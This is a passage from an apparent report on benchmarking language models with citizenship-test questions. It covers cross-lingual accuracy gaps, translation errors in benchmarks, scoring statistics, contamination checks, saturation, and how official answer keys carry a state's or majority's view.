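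CAB-Igbo reports a drop in accuracy that has little to do with knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, chose the right option 99.0% of the time in English. With the questions in Igbo and the instructions still in English, it scored 91.6%. When Uzor and colleagues put the instructions in Igbo too, it scored 46.1%. The questions and options were the same in the last two conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 45-point drop between them. A linguist later found minor problems with the phrasing of the Igbo instructions, which may have contributed.

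#### Separating language skill from knowledge

In *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues tried to separate the two causes across 79 models and 13 languages. Each model answered general and cultural multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. The general questions, 2,058 per language, came from the culture-neutral part of Global MMLU. The cultural questions came from regional benchmarks, many of which draw on local exams, and ranged from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. The researchers used the drop in scores on the general questions to measure the effect of working in the local language, then checked whether scores on the cultural questions dropped as much.

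They could not simply compare percentages, because the two sets differ in difficulty. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of mistakes, while a fall from 50% to 40% adds only a fifth. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

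P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73%. On this scale, the fall from 90% to 80% is worth 0.81 units and the fall from 50% to 40% is worth 0.41.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that translation does not change a question's difficulty. They then estimated four abilities for each model and language, one for each combination of question type and prompt language, and calculated three gaps:

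GlobalGap = θ(general, local) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural, local) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

A positive KnowledgeGap means the model does better on cultural questions in the local language than expected from its general weakness in that language. The table shows average gaps for languages grouped by how much digital text and data they have, from level 1 (little) to level 4 (a lot).

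| Level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 41% chance in the local language if the question were general, and a 64% chance if it were cultural. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Nepali gives better access than English to knowledge of Nepal, but that models' weak Nepali hides the advantage. An evaluator who saw only the drop on cultural questions might conclude that English gives better access.

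In the main comparison, which covers a representative selection of the models, GlobalGap was below zero for every model and language, and KnowledgeGap was above zero in 98% of cases. Four commercial models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) lost relatively little by working in the local language. For most languages, they answered the cultural questions better in the local language than in English, so the advantage was visible even without the correction.

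The weak point is the assumption about translation. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language. Suppose a model's ability is *t* units lower on translated questions. That lowers GlobalGap by *t*, because the local versions of the general questions are translations. It also raises LocalGap by *t*, because the English versions of the cultural questions are translations. KnowledgeGap therefore rises by 2*t*, even if the local language gives no better access to knowledge. The average KnowledgeGap across the 13 languages is about 0.75, so a *t* of 0.38 would account for all of it. A drop of that size would reduce a 70% chance of a correct answer to about 61%.

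Probably not much was lost in translation. Native speakers rated every English version of the cultural questions, and the researchers kept only the good ones. Translation also doesn't easily explain the differences between models from different countries. On the Chinese questions, Chinese models had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44 and other models 0.74, although all of them answered the same translations. Chinese models have presumably seen more Chinese text about China. Still, translation loss could account for some of the advantage. Writing a few hundred general questions in the local language and then translating them into English would show how much.

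The Igbo results only partly fit this account. Most of the models explained Igbo customs about as badly in English as in Igbo, so weak Igbo can't be the main reason for their low scores. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the question and the instructions were in Igbo. It also wrote nearly faultless Igbo, and Zhang and colleagues would expect the advantage to appear in such a model.

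A ministry choosing a chatbot for residents who speak Nepali should compare scores in Nepali, whatever explains them, because those residents will get the Nepali answers. Anyone trying to improve the chatbot needs to know why its score is low. More Nepali text of any kind may help if the model handles the language badly, but a model that lacks the facts needs documents about Nepal.

### Errors in translated and machine-made items

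A translation can also be wrong. One accepted answer to the first question on the American (USCIS) list is "Constitution-based federal republic". A Spanish version on USAHello's website translated this as "Constitución basada en la República federal", which means a constitution based on the federal republic. A program that compared a model's Spanish answers with this key could reject the correct phrase.

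The Icelandic study *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* shows how common such errors can be. Three of its researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table gives the results for five machine-translated or machine-written sets.

| Benchmark | How it was made | Valid items |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Machine translation | None in the sample |
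| MMLU (general knowledge) | Machine translation | Under 10% |
| ARC (school science), EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% |
| ARC, version by the Icelandic company Miðeind | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 55% |
| MultiWikiQA (questions on Wikipedia articles) | Written by a language model | Under half |

By contrast, the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, contained no severely flawed items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, translated both versions of ARC, so the translation model doesn't explain the difference between 20% and 55%. In EuroEval's published data, one question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" 399 times in a row.

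Adapting names caused a different error. In Miðeind's version, a question about the man who invented a process for reducing bacteria in milk had Louis Pasteur's name changed to "Louis Guðmundsson". The same treatment would ruin a question about Thomas Jefferson. In a reading test called Belebele, the answer key itself was wrong because the right answer to one question, the country Turkey, had been translated as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. Belebele's makers said that human experts had translated the test without machine help, but the Icelandic researchers suspect that the translators used a machine anyway.

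These percentages are rough. The reviewers knew which benchmarks came from machines, and the MMLU sample had only 28 items. The reviewers also agreed poorly on three of the sets, including MMLU and HellaSwag, although none of them found any valid items in HellaSwag. The study did not test whether the errors change the ranking of models. A strong model can often answer correctly despite clumsy wording, so many flawed items may still work. A wrong key is worse because it penalizes correct answers.

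The researchers recommend using questions written by native speakers and checking at least a sample of any machine translation. For a citizenship test of a few hundred items, an evaluator can check them all. A native speaker who answered each translated question without seeing the original would notice the turkey error, and probably the Louis Guðmundsson error too.

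## Scoring the answers and ruling out memorised ones

The simplest score is the share of questions a model gets right. That share includes lucky guesses, changes somewhat with the choice of questions, and may include answers the model saw in training.

### Correcting for guessing

Someone who guesses blindly on three-option items gets a third of them right on average. The usual correction rescales the score so that blind guessing gives 0% and a perfect paper still gives 100%:

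corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 69% on three-option items becomes (0.69 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.535, or about 54%. With four options, 69% becomes 59%. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used this formula, under the name Cohen's kappa, because the questions in different exam subjects had different numbers of options.

The correction also makes national pass marks easier to compare.

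| Test | Pass mark | Chance level | Corrected pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 80% | 37% | 68% |
| United States | 60% | close to 0% | 60% |
| Germany | 52% | 25% | 35% |

Denmark still has the highest pass mark, but its lead over the United States shrinks from 20 points to eight.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options, but a model can often rule some out. If a model knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the rest, it scores 80%, which the formula lowers only to 73%. The formula also underestimates what a model knows if the model declines to answer when it doesn't know. A model that knows 60% of the answers and never guesses scores 60%, but the formula lowers this to 47%. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and blank answers separately.

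### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. For items with only right and wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is then

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of items. For a model at 90%, the margin is about 9 points on one 45-item Danish sitting and about 2.4 points on the 605 items of the Danish thesis dataset. Correcting for guessing widens the margin as well, since it divides everything by (1 − chance). On three-option items, 2.4 points become 3.6.

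The formula works badly on short tests and when scores are near 100%. It gives a model that answers all 45 questions correctly a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that its true score is certain to be 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For 45 right out of 45, the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 100%. For 41 out of 45, the simple formula gives 83% to 99%, entirely above the Danish pass mark, while the Wilson interval gives 79% to 96%, which extends slightly below it.

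Both methods also assume that the questions are independent, which is false when a benchmark repeats a question or includes it in several languages. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a maths test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating these as 2,500 separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the repetition gave 1.62. SwitzerlandQA has the same questions in five languages, so anyone who pools results across its languages needs to make the same adjustment.

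The margin doesn't apply if an evaluator cares only about one fixed set of questions, because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Wang's example is a driving theory test with published questions, and the German citizenship test is similar. The margin does apply if someone uses the score to claim that the model knows German civics in general.

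A model may also give different answers to the same question. GPT-3's score on the Canadian practice questions, for example, varied between 88% and 92%. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once narrows the margin of error by about 29%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

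Models that are being compared should answer the same questions. As Wang explains, if one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had an easier exam. The evaluator should then compare the models item by item, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

Suppose model A gets 545 of the 605 Danish items right (90.1%) and model B gets 527 (87.1%). If the evaluator treats these as two separate scores, the three-point difference has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The evaluator then counts the items on which the models disagree.

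| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 515 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 48 |

If *a* is the number of items that only A got right and *b* the number that only B got right, the margin for the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

With *a* = 30 and *b* = 12, it is 2.1 points, so A's lead is probably real. If the models had disagreed on 100 items, split 59 to 41, their totals could have been the same, but the margin would have been 3.2 points and the result unclear. Readers can't work this out from two percentages, which is a good reason to publish each model's answer to every item.

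On a coding test with 164 problems, Wang found that two typical models' separate scores had to differ by 11 points to show a real difference. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced this to eight points, and doing so while averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between two and four.

Comparing many models also increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 95% level. An evaluator who compares every pair needs a stricter threshold or one statistical model that covers all the pairs.

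### Pass marks and human results

Governments set pass marks for people, who can do many things the exam doesn't check. A person who passes the American test with 60% can presumably also read a letter from the tax office and ask a neighbour for help, but a language model with the same score may not be able to use any of the facts it recalled.

A human pass mark can reveal little about models, as results on medical exams show. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026. All 14 scored above the human pass mark of 60% on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 67.5%. When the researchers removed the answer options from this exam and two similar question sets, the average score of the 12 models in their main comparison fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

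Results for people also depend heavily on how someone collected them. The table gives three results for the American citizenship test.

| Who answered | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adult US citizens, June 2022 | 20 multiple-choice practice questions, without preparation | 85% got at least 12 right |
| Americans, 2018 | A multiple-choice survey based on the test | 36% passed |
| Applicants for citizenship, as of 2022 | Up to 10 oral questions from a public list, usually after studying | 91% passed |

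In a survey by the polling firm YouGov, people who answered all 20 questions got about 15 right on average. Even adults under 45 averaged 14, which is above the pass mark. But *What If All U.S. Students Had to Pass the Citizenship Test* (Chan, 2026) reports that in a 2018 survey by the Institute for Citizens & Scholars, fewer than one in five people under 45 would have passed.

The wrong options probably explain part of the gap. Both surveys asked what Benjamin Franklin was famous for. In the 2018 survey, which offered inventing the light bulb as an option, 24% answered correctly. In YouGov's version, 46% did, and the popular wrong answers were that he was the youngest member of the Constitutional Convention or the third president. YouGov also says it accidentally gave one question two right answers, and 92% of people got that one right.

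A newspaper could therefore report that a model scoring 80% beats most Americans or that it does about as well as the average American, depending on which survey it used. The fairest human baseline comes from giving people the same questions in the same format as the model. Evaluators who take a baseline from elsewhere should state who took part, how many there were, when they were tested and whether they had studied.

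### Why memorised answers matter

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Citizenship tests are especially prone to it, because governments publish the questions and practice sites copy them.

It isn't obvious that memorised answers are a problem with civic facts, since the items are supposed to test recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. For example, the first question in *Indfødsretsprøven* (2025), the Danish exam paper of 27 May 2025, is what the constitutional amendment of 1915 introduced. A model that learned from history books that it gave women the vote in parliamentary elections would get the point, and so would a model that learned only that the answer to this question is B. But the first model can probably also answer related questions, such as who could vote before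 1915. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge of Danish history relies on correct answers reflecting this wider knowledge, because the exam covers only a small sample of it.

Chan notes that human applicants can also pass the American test by rote, because the questions and answers are public. They have to make an effort to memorise the answers, but a model may pick up the whole list without anyone intending it.

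*Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes kinds of contamination by whether the training data contains the exact item, a reworded version, its source document, or a discussion of the benchmark. Each kind affects scores differently. A model may also have stored an item without using it when it answers.

### Checking for memorised answers

#### Shuffled options

The simplest check for memorisation is to change the order of the options. Question 26 in the Danish test paper asks what Denmark joined in 1949, and the right answer is option B, NATO. Moving NATO to option A will expose a model that has stored only the letter B for question 26, but not one that has stored the word "NATO" along with the question. Shuffling can also cause false alarms, since some models tend to favour one position. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging over all six possible orders.

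#### Reworded questions

A model that depends on the exact wording of a question should do worse when the wording changes. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 MMLU questions and tested six models from 2024 and 2025. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points, and by 7.0 points when the questions described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. These figures are not very reliable, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and its score rose by 8.9 points on them. Some rewordings may also have been harder than the originals.

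Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared each model with a clean one. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded items than on the originals, so without the comparison every model would have looked contaminated. They also checked the method on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Training on the original questions produced a gap of 18.7 points between original and reworded items, after subtracting the clean model's gap. The method completely missed models trained on the reworded versions. This is a risk for citizenship tests because practice sites often reword official questions.

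Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded items and found a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. They conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely changes the order, because most models have seen much the same material. This supports rough comparisons, but the models dated from around 2023 and 2024 and ranged from weak to strong. In such a mixed group, small shifts hardly affect the correlation, though they could still reverse the order of two good models that are a point apart. The benchmarks were also well-known English ones, and models may differ more in how much of a national test they have seen. For example, a Danish developer who trains on Danish government documents may include far more old exam papers than an American competitor, which would favour the Danish model.

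#### Reversed facts and replaced answers

One question in the Danish paper is which party Poul Schlüter, prime minister from 1982 to 1993, belonged to. An evaluator can reverse it and ask which Conservative was prime minister in those years. With yes/no questions, a small change in wording can turn the correct answer from yes to no. If "Can women be bishops in the Danish national church?" becomes "Must a bishop in the Danish national church be a man?", a model that has memorised "yes" will get it wrong.

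Language models sometimes learn a fact in only one direction, even from an encyclopedia. A model that fails a reversed question therefore has fragile knowledge of the fact, but may not have learned it from the exam.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers", so that a model has to reject every other option. On the English version of MMLU, the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 2024, fell from 84% to 58%. The models they tested lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The models could hardly have memorised the unpublished exam, so most of the loss must have another cause. One likely cause is that "none of the others" is usually a wrong option in real exams, and models have learned to avoid it.

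#### Filling in missing parts

Another way to check for memorisation is to hide part of an item and see whether the model can restore it. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed 12 models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. The best models recovered about a quarter of the hidden questions. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could recover than on the others. This gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options.

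These gaps probably overestimate what memory contributes, because when a question is easy to answer, its wording may also be easier to guess from the options. One question in the Danish paper has the cathedrals of Viborg, Roskilde and Ribe as options. A model that knows some Danish history could guess that the question asks where most of the country's kings and queens are buried, without having seen the exam.

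Reddy and Karmakar tried something similar with MMLU. They hid either a wrong option or one long word in the question, and counted 72.5% of the items as contaminated because models could restore enough of the missing text. That figure is almost certainly too high, since a reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that, in a related test of language understanding, a 2026 model restored the exact word in 43% to 70% of sentence pairs, but in only 23% to 35% when the hidden word did not appear elsewhere in the item.

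#### Text-overlap searches

If a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator can search it for the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the data behind an earlier version of OLMo, a fully open model, for 13-word sequences from two benchmarks in which a model reads a text and decides whether a statement follows from it. In the first two parts of one benchmark, they found the source text for more than 70% of items, but found long statements written for the test for only 1% to 4%. A search for a citizenship test could likewise find many matches for the Wikipedia article and few for the question.

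Many citizenship questions are too short for this method. The Danish for "What is Greenland's largest town called?" has only five words and could appear in text unrelated to the test. Searching for the question together with its options would be more reliable, though copies may format them differently. The search also misses rewordings and translations, and most commercial developers don't publish their training data. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, but a page on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data.

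Some other methods try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour or the probabilities it assigns to text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested such methods on models that had trained on benchmark questions and were then trained further in reasoning. Three methods averaged between 47% and 57% on a scale where 50% is chance. One that compared the model with a reference model averaged 88%, but an evaluator may not have a suitable reference model.

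#### Items written after training ended

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used this to settle an argument about whether models had memorised MNLI, one of the two benchmarks they had searched for. Models could still answer many MNLI questions after the researchers deleted all the nouns, which looked like memorisation. The researchers then wrote 368 new items based on texts published after 1 September 2026, and 14 volunteers checked them. All eight models handled missing nouns better on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its usual clues. They were relying on clues in the wording, such as a "not" that suggests a contradiction, rather than on memory.

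A new item can still be too easy or contain similar clues, and it stays new only until it appears online. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes regularly replacing items as a way to prevent contamination rather than detect it, and notes that this takes continuous work.

### An example: the Danish news questions

Each sitting of the Danish exam includes five questions about the previous six months. These provide a regular supply of fresh items, but with two sittings a year, it takes three years to collect 30. If a model gets 24 of them right, its score is 80%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 14 points. If the same model gets 92% on older questions from the study booklet, the 12-point difference could be due to memorisation, but also to chance or to the recent questions being harder.

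Timing is an even bigger problem. An exam question about an event is a fair test only for a model whose training ended after the event and before the exam. If training ended earlier, the model can't know about the event without a web search, so a wrong answer shows only that its training data is old. The model may have seen the exam paper if its training ended later.

Some news questions can be answered without recent news. The May 2025 paper asks which anniversary fell on 5 May 2025. The right answer is 80 years since Denmark's liberation after the Second World War, which a model can work out if it has learned that the liberation was in 1945.

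New questions about old facts work better. The evaluator can write questions about facts in the study booklet that no exam has used, and keep them offline. With 150 such questions, the margin of error at a score of 80% is about six percentage points. To check whether the new questions are harder, the evaluator can give the old and new questions to people who haven't seen the old exam papers. If people do equally well on both sets and a model scores ten points lower on the new one, memorisation is a likely explanation.

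### Whether Daisy's low scores speak against contamination

The five models tested on the Daisy benchmark scored poorly, although they had almost certainly been trained on Danish Wikipedia, the source of the benchmark's questions. Nielsen and colleagues see this as evidence against contamination, arguing that the models should have done well if contamination had dominated the results.

The argument does show that memorisation can't have inflated those scores by much, because the scores were low. It is weaker evidence about contamination in general. The models had seen the source documents, but Gemma 3 27B generated the questions from them later, so none of the models had trained on the items. Training on an article once or twice is very different from training on hundreds of copies of a question with its answer. The results from OLMo's training data are consistent with this distinction. Talman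 and Chatzikyriakidis found no evidence that models did better on damaged items when the source text was in the training data.

Low scores on open questions also don't prove that a model failed to store the facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44% after further training on a specialised subject. Its multiple-choice scores on other benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly, so it could apparently still recognise facts that it no longer produced in answer to open questions. Nielsen and colleagues likewise suggest that models may hold the knowledge without retrieving it reliably. Daisy's strict marking by word overlap lowers the scores further.

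The argument doesn't hold for citizenship tests, because their questions are online and models often score highly on them. It may not hold for Daisy much longer either, because Daisy's questions are now public. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that separating memorisation from retrieval would take unpublished or newer material. One way would be to write new questions from the same Wikipedia pages and give both sets to models trained after Daisy's release. If the models did clearly better on the published questions, that would suggest contamination.

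### When the strongest models score near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and too close together to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. They calculate a saturation index from the scores of the best model (*s*₁) and the fifth best (*s*₅):

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

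index = e^(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the top five are practically indistinguishable, and 0.7 or more counts as high.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate their index with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate their results. If the best model got 98% on the 605 Danish items and the fifth-best got 96%, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the index would be 0.84, which is high. Using 605 itself instead of its square root, the standard error would be one point and the index would be 0.02, which is low. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one can still distinguish the best models. An evaluator who has each model's answer to every item can compare the models directly.

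Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, although the result for size follows partly from the formula. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with open questions became saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones.

Removing the options can still help separate models in the short term. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did so, larger models' average lead over smaller ones from the same developer grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Open answers would probably have a similar effect on a citizenship test.

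Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. If all the candidates for a ministry's chatbot score 98% on an uncontaminated test of civic facts, the ministry can stop worrying about those facts and choose on other grounds, such as how well the models handle residents' questions.

An old test also remains useful for weaker models. On the medical licensing questions, the six larger models scored within six points of one another, while the smaller ones ranged from 67% to 94%. A city that wants to run a small model on its own computers could therefore learn a lot from a citizenship test that no longer separates the largest models. Developers can also use such a test to check whether compressing a model or training it further has damaged it. A fall from 98% to 93% on the same 605 items would indicate damage.

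The few remaining errors can help improve the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal took the questions that all 12 models missed and looked for those where at least eight chose the same wrong option. In a citizenship test, such agreement could mean that the models share a misconception or that the answer key is out of date. Someone who knows the country should check those questions before anyone counts them as mistakes.

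## How the questions carry a state's or a majority's view

A question can be clear, up to date and hard to guess, and still present a country the way its government or its majority prefers to see it. This view can enter a test through the choice of topics, the wording of a question, the answer that counts as correct, or what the test's makers leave out. Benchmark makers who copy official questions also copy any slant in them.

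### The choice of topics

When the British test began in 2005, it was mostly about daily life. The official handbook had a history chapter, but the test didn't cover it. In 2013, the Home Office made history and culture part of the test and removed much of the practical material. Thom Brooks compared the editions in *The Life in the UK citizenship test and the urgent need for its reform* and found that the number of sentences about education fell from 115 to 17. The new handbook no longer explained how to register with a doctor. The facts it included were often like the height of the London Eye, which it gave in feet and metres. About eight of the 24 questions in each official practice test come from the history chapter. By Brooks's count, the handbook also highlights 67 men and 13 women in history, sport and the arts.

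This can affect which model scores higher, even though it doesn't make any single question wrong. A model that has learned a lot about Tudor kings will beat one that is better at explaining how to find a doctor, and a reader who sees only the total score will conclude that the first model knows Britain better.

Denmark's values questions raise a similar problem, since they cover the relation between religion and the law. The 2020 exam question about whether a judge may wear religious symbols in court also does, though it predates the separate values section. The answer is no, because parliament banned such symbols in 2009 after a dispute that was mainly about Muslim headscarves. The examiners could just as well have asked which church the constitution requires the state to support (the Evangelical Lutheran one). Both questions have answers that anyone can look up, but they give quite different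 impressions of how secular Denmark is.

### The wording of a question

Two questions on the American citizenship test show how wording can turn a fact into a judgement. The 2008 version, listed in USCIS's *Civics (History and Government) Questions for the Naturalization Test* (2017), included questions on when men must register for the Selective Service, the system for a military draft, and when federal tax forms are due. For the 2025 version, USCIS replaced the tax question with "Why is it important to pay federal taxes?" The new Selective Service question states that registering is important and asks for one reason why.

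"Required by law" is an accepted answer to both new questions, so applicants don't have to profess a belief. But their wording now assumes something that a pacifist, for example, might reject. Another item, "Why is the Electoral College important?", leaves little room for the common criticism that the system can give the presidency to the candidate with fewer votes.

Word choice also shapes the British handbook's account of decolonisation, which it describes as "an orderly transition from Empire to Commonwealth, with countries being granted their independence". Historians objected to this passage in an open letter, History Journal's *Historians Call for a Review of Home Office Citizenship and Settlement Test* (2020), which had more than 600 signatures by that September. They point out that decolonisation was often violent, for instance in India and during the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya. The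 word "granted" also makes independence sound like a British gift, and the historians complain that people in the colonies never appear as actors in the handbook's history.

The handbook does add "for the most part", which allows for exceptions, but a test item would probably drop that qualification. If the passage became a true-or-false statement that the Empire ended in an orderly way, the expected answer would be "true", and a model that knew about Kenya might well choose "false".

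A statement can also be accurate but misleading. One official practice question asks whether the public voted Winston Churchill the greatest Briton of all time. The expected answer is "true", and such a vote did take place. But Brooks explains that it was a BBC television contest in 2002 in which viewers paid for each phone call, could vote as often as they liked, and had to choose from ten finalists. The result is weak evidence of what the British public thought in 2002, let alone what it thinks now.

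### The answer that counts as correct

The American test has had three versions since 2008, and comparing them shows how officials changed the answer key. USCIS introduced a new version in December 2020 and dropped it in early 2021, on the grounds that it might create barriers to naturalisation, according to the League of Women Voters. The 2025 version restored most of it.

#### Whom a senator represents

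In the 2008 version, the accepted answer to whom a U.S. senator represents was "all people of the state". In the 2020 version, it was "citizens of their state". The 2025 key accepts both "citizens" and "people", and USAHello lists the addition of "people" as one of the changes from 2020. A model that answered "everyone who lives in the state" would have been right in 2008, wrong in 2020 and right in 2025, although the Senate worked the same way throughout.

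The disagreement is about what "represent" means. Only citizens can vote for a senator, which supports the 2020 answer. But senators' offices also help residents who aren't citizens, and the Constitution requires seats in the House of Representatives to be divided among the states based on all residents. Unlike a question about the length of a senator's term, this one can't be settled by looking up a number.

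#### Citizenship by birth

According to The Independent, the 2020 answer key to the question of how people can become citizens listed "be born in the United States". The 2025 key adds "under the conditions set by the 14th Amendment". Another question in the USCIS list quotes the amendment's condition that a person born in the country must also be "subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

These words are politically disputed. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order to deny citizenship to many children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or on temporary visas. The administration argued that such children did not meet the condition. When USCIS published the new key that September, opponents were challenging the order in court.

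The new answer is hard to fault if taken literally. The amendment does set a condition, and the older answer ignored a long-standing exception for the children of foreign diplomats. Both sides in the dispute could accept the new answer, since they disagree about what the condition means. But a program that uses the answer key to mark a model strictly could reject "by being born in the United States" as incomplete, even though officials accepted it in 2020 and most people would consider it a normal answer.

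#### The causes of wars

Applicants who took the 2008 version of the US citizenship test could be asked to name one problem that led to the Civil War. USCIS accepted "slavery", "economic reasons" and "states' rights". Historians generally consider slavery the main cause, and the right the seceding states most wanted to protect was owning slaves. A model that answered only "states' rights" would still get full marks.

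The 2025 USCIS list dropped the question about the causes of the Civil War, which removed a dubious answer but left no question on the subject. The list does include "What U.S. war ended slavery?", which connects the war to slavery without explaining why the war began. USCIS also stopped listing "the War between the States", a name long popular in the South, as an alternative name for the war.

The only accepted answer to "Why did the United States enter the Vietnam War?" is "to stop the spread of communism". This was the government's main stated reason, and few historians would leave it out, but many would add others, such as a fear of losing credibility with allies. An applicant can give the expected answer without claiming that it is the whole explanation, but the question suggests that it is.

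Some answer keys are wrong because they are out of date, not because they reflect a political view. Brooks reports that an official British study guide gave the number of parliamentary constituencies as 646 after it had risen to 650, and that 650 was not among the options.

### What the test leaves out

According to the British handbook, slavery was illegal within Britain but was "a fully established overseas industry" by the 18th century. The historians' letter in History Journal disputes the first claim, because the law was unclear at the time and many people in Britain were held as slaves. The letter also objects to omissions. Despite its many dates and figures, the handbook doesn't mention that British ships transported more than three million enslaved people, or that any of them died. It presents abolition as a British achievement in which enslaved people had no part. Of the more than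 200 people it names, the only one of colonial origin is Sake Dean Mahomet, who helped found England's first curry house in 1810.

The study guide's treatment of recent politics has gaps too. Prospect's *Cheese rolling and Henry VIII's wives* (2021), an account by a European resident who took the test, notes that the guide credits Margaret Thatcher with a role in ending the Cold War but doesn't mention her resistance to economic sanctions against South Africa under apartheid.

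The American list includes a question about why the colonists came to America but none about the tens of millions of people who immigrated after independence, which is a surprising omission for a test that immigrants take.

Greenland's status after 1953 shows how an answer can be legally correct and still leave out the main dispute. The Danish constitution of that year applies to the whole kingdom, and in the official account it ended Greenland's time as a colony. If a question asks what Greenland became in 1953, the expected answer is "part of the Danish kingdom". This is the legal position, which the United Nations accepted in 1954. Greenland's provincial council had approved the change, but ordinary Greenlanders had no vote in the referendum on the constitution, and nobody offered them independence. Some Greenlandic politicians argue that colonial rule continued in practice for decades.

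Omissions are harder for an evaluator to notice than a biased answer key, because they never lower a model's score. A model that has learned nothing about Mau Mau or the 1953 referendum can still get a perfect score on a test with no questions about them.

### The governments' case for the tests

Governments have reasonable arguments for setting these exams and choosing what goes in them. US law requires applicants to know the fundamentals of the country's history and of the principles and form of its government, and someone has to decide what those fundamentals are. The official notice in AILA's *USCIS Notice of Implementation of 2025 Naturalization Civics Test* (2025) gives them as the content of the new test. In its press release, USCIS describes naturalisation as a privilege that brings important rights and responsibilities, and presents the new test as one of many steps to restore integrity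 to the process and carry out what Congress intended.

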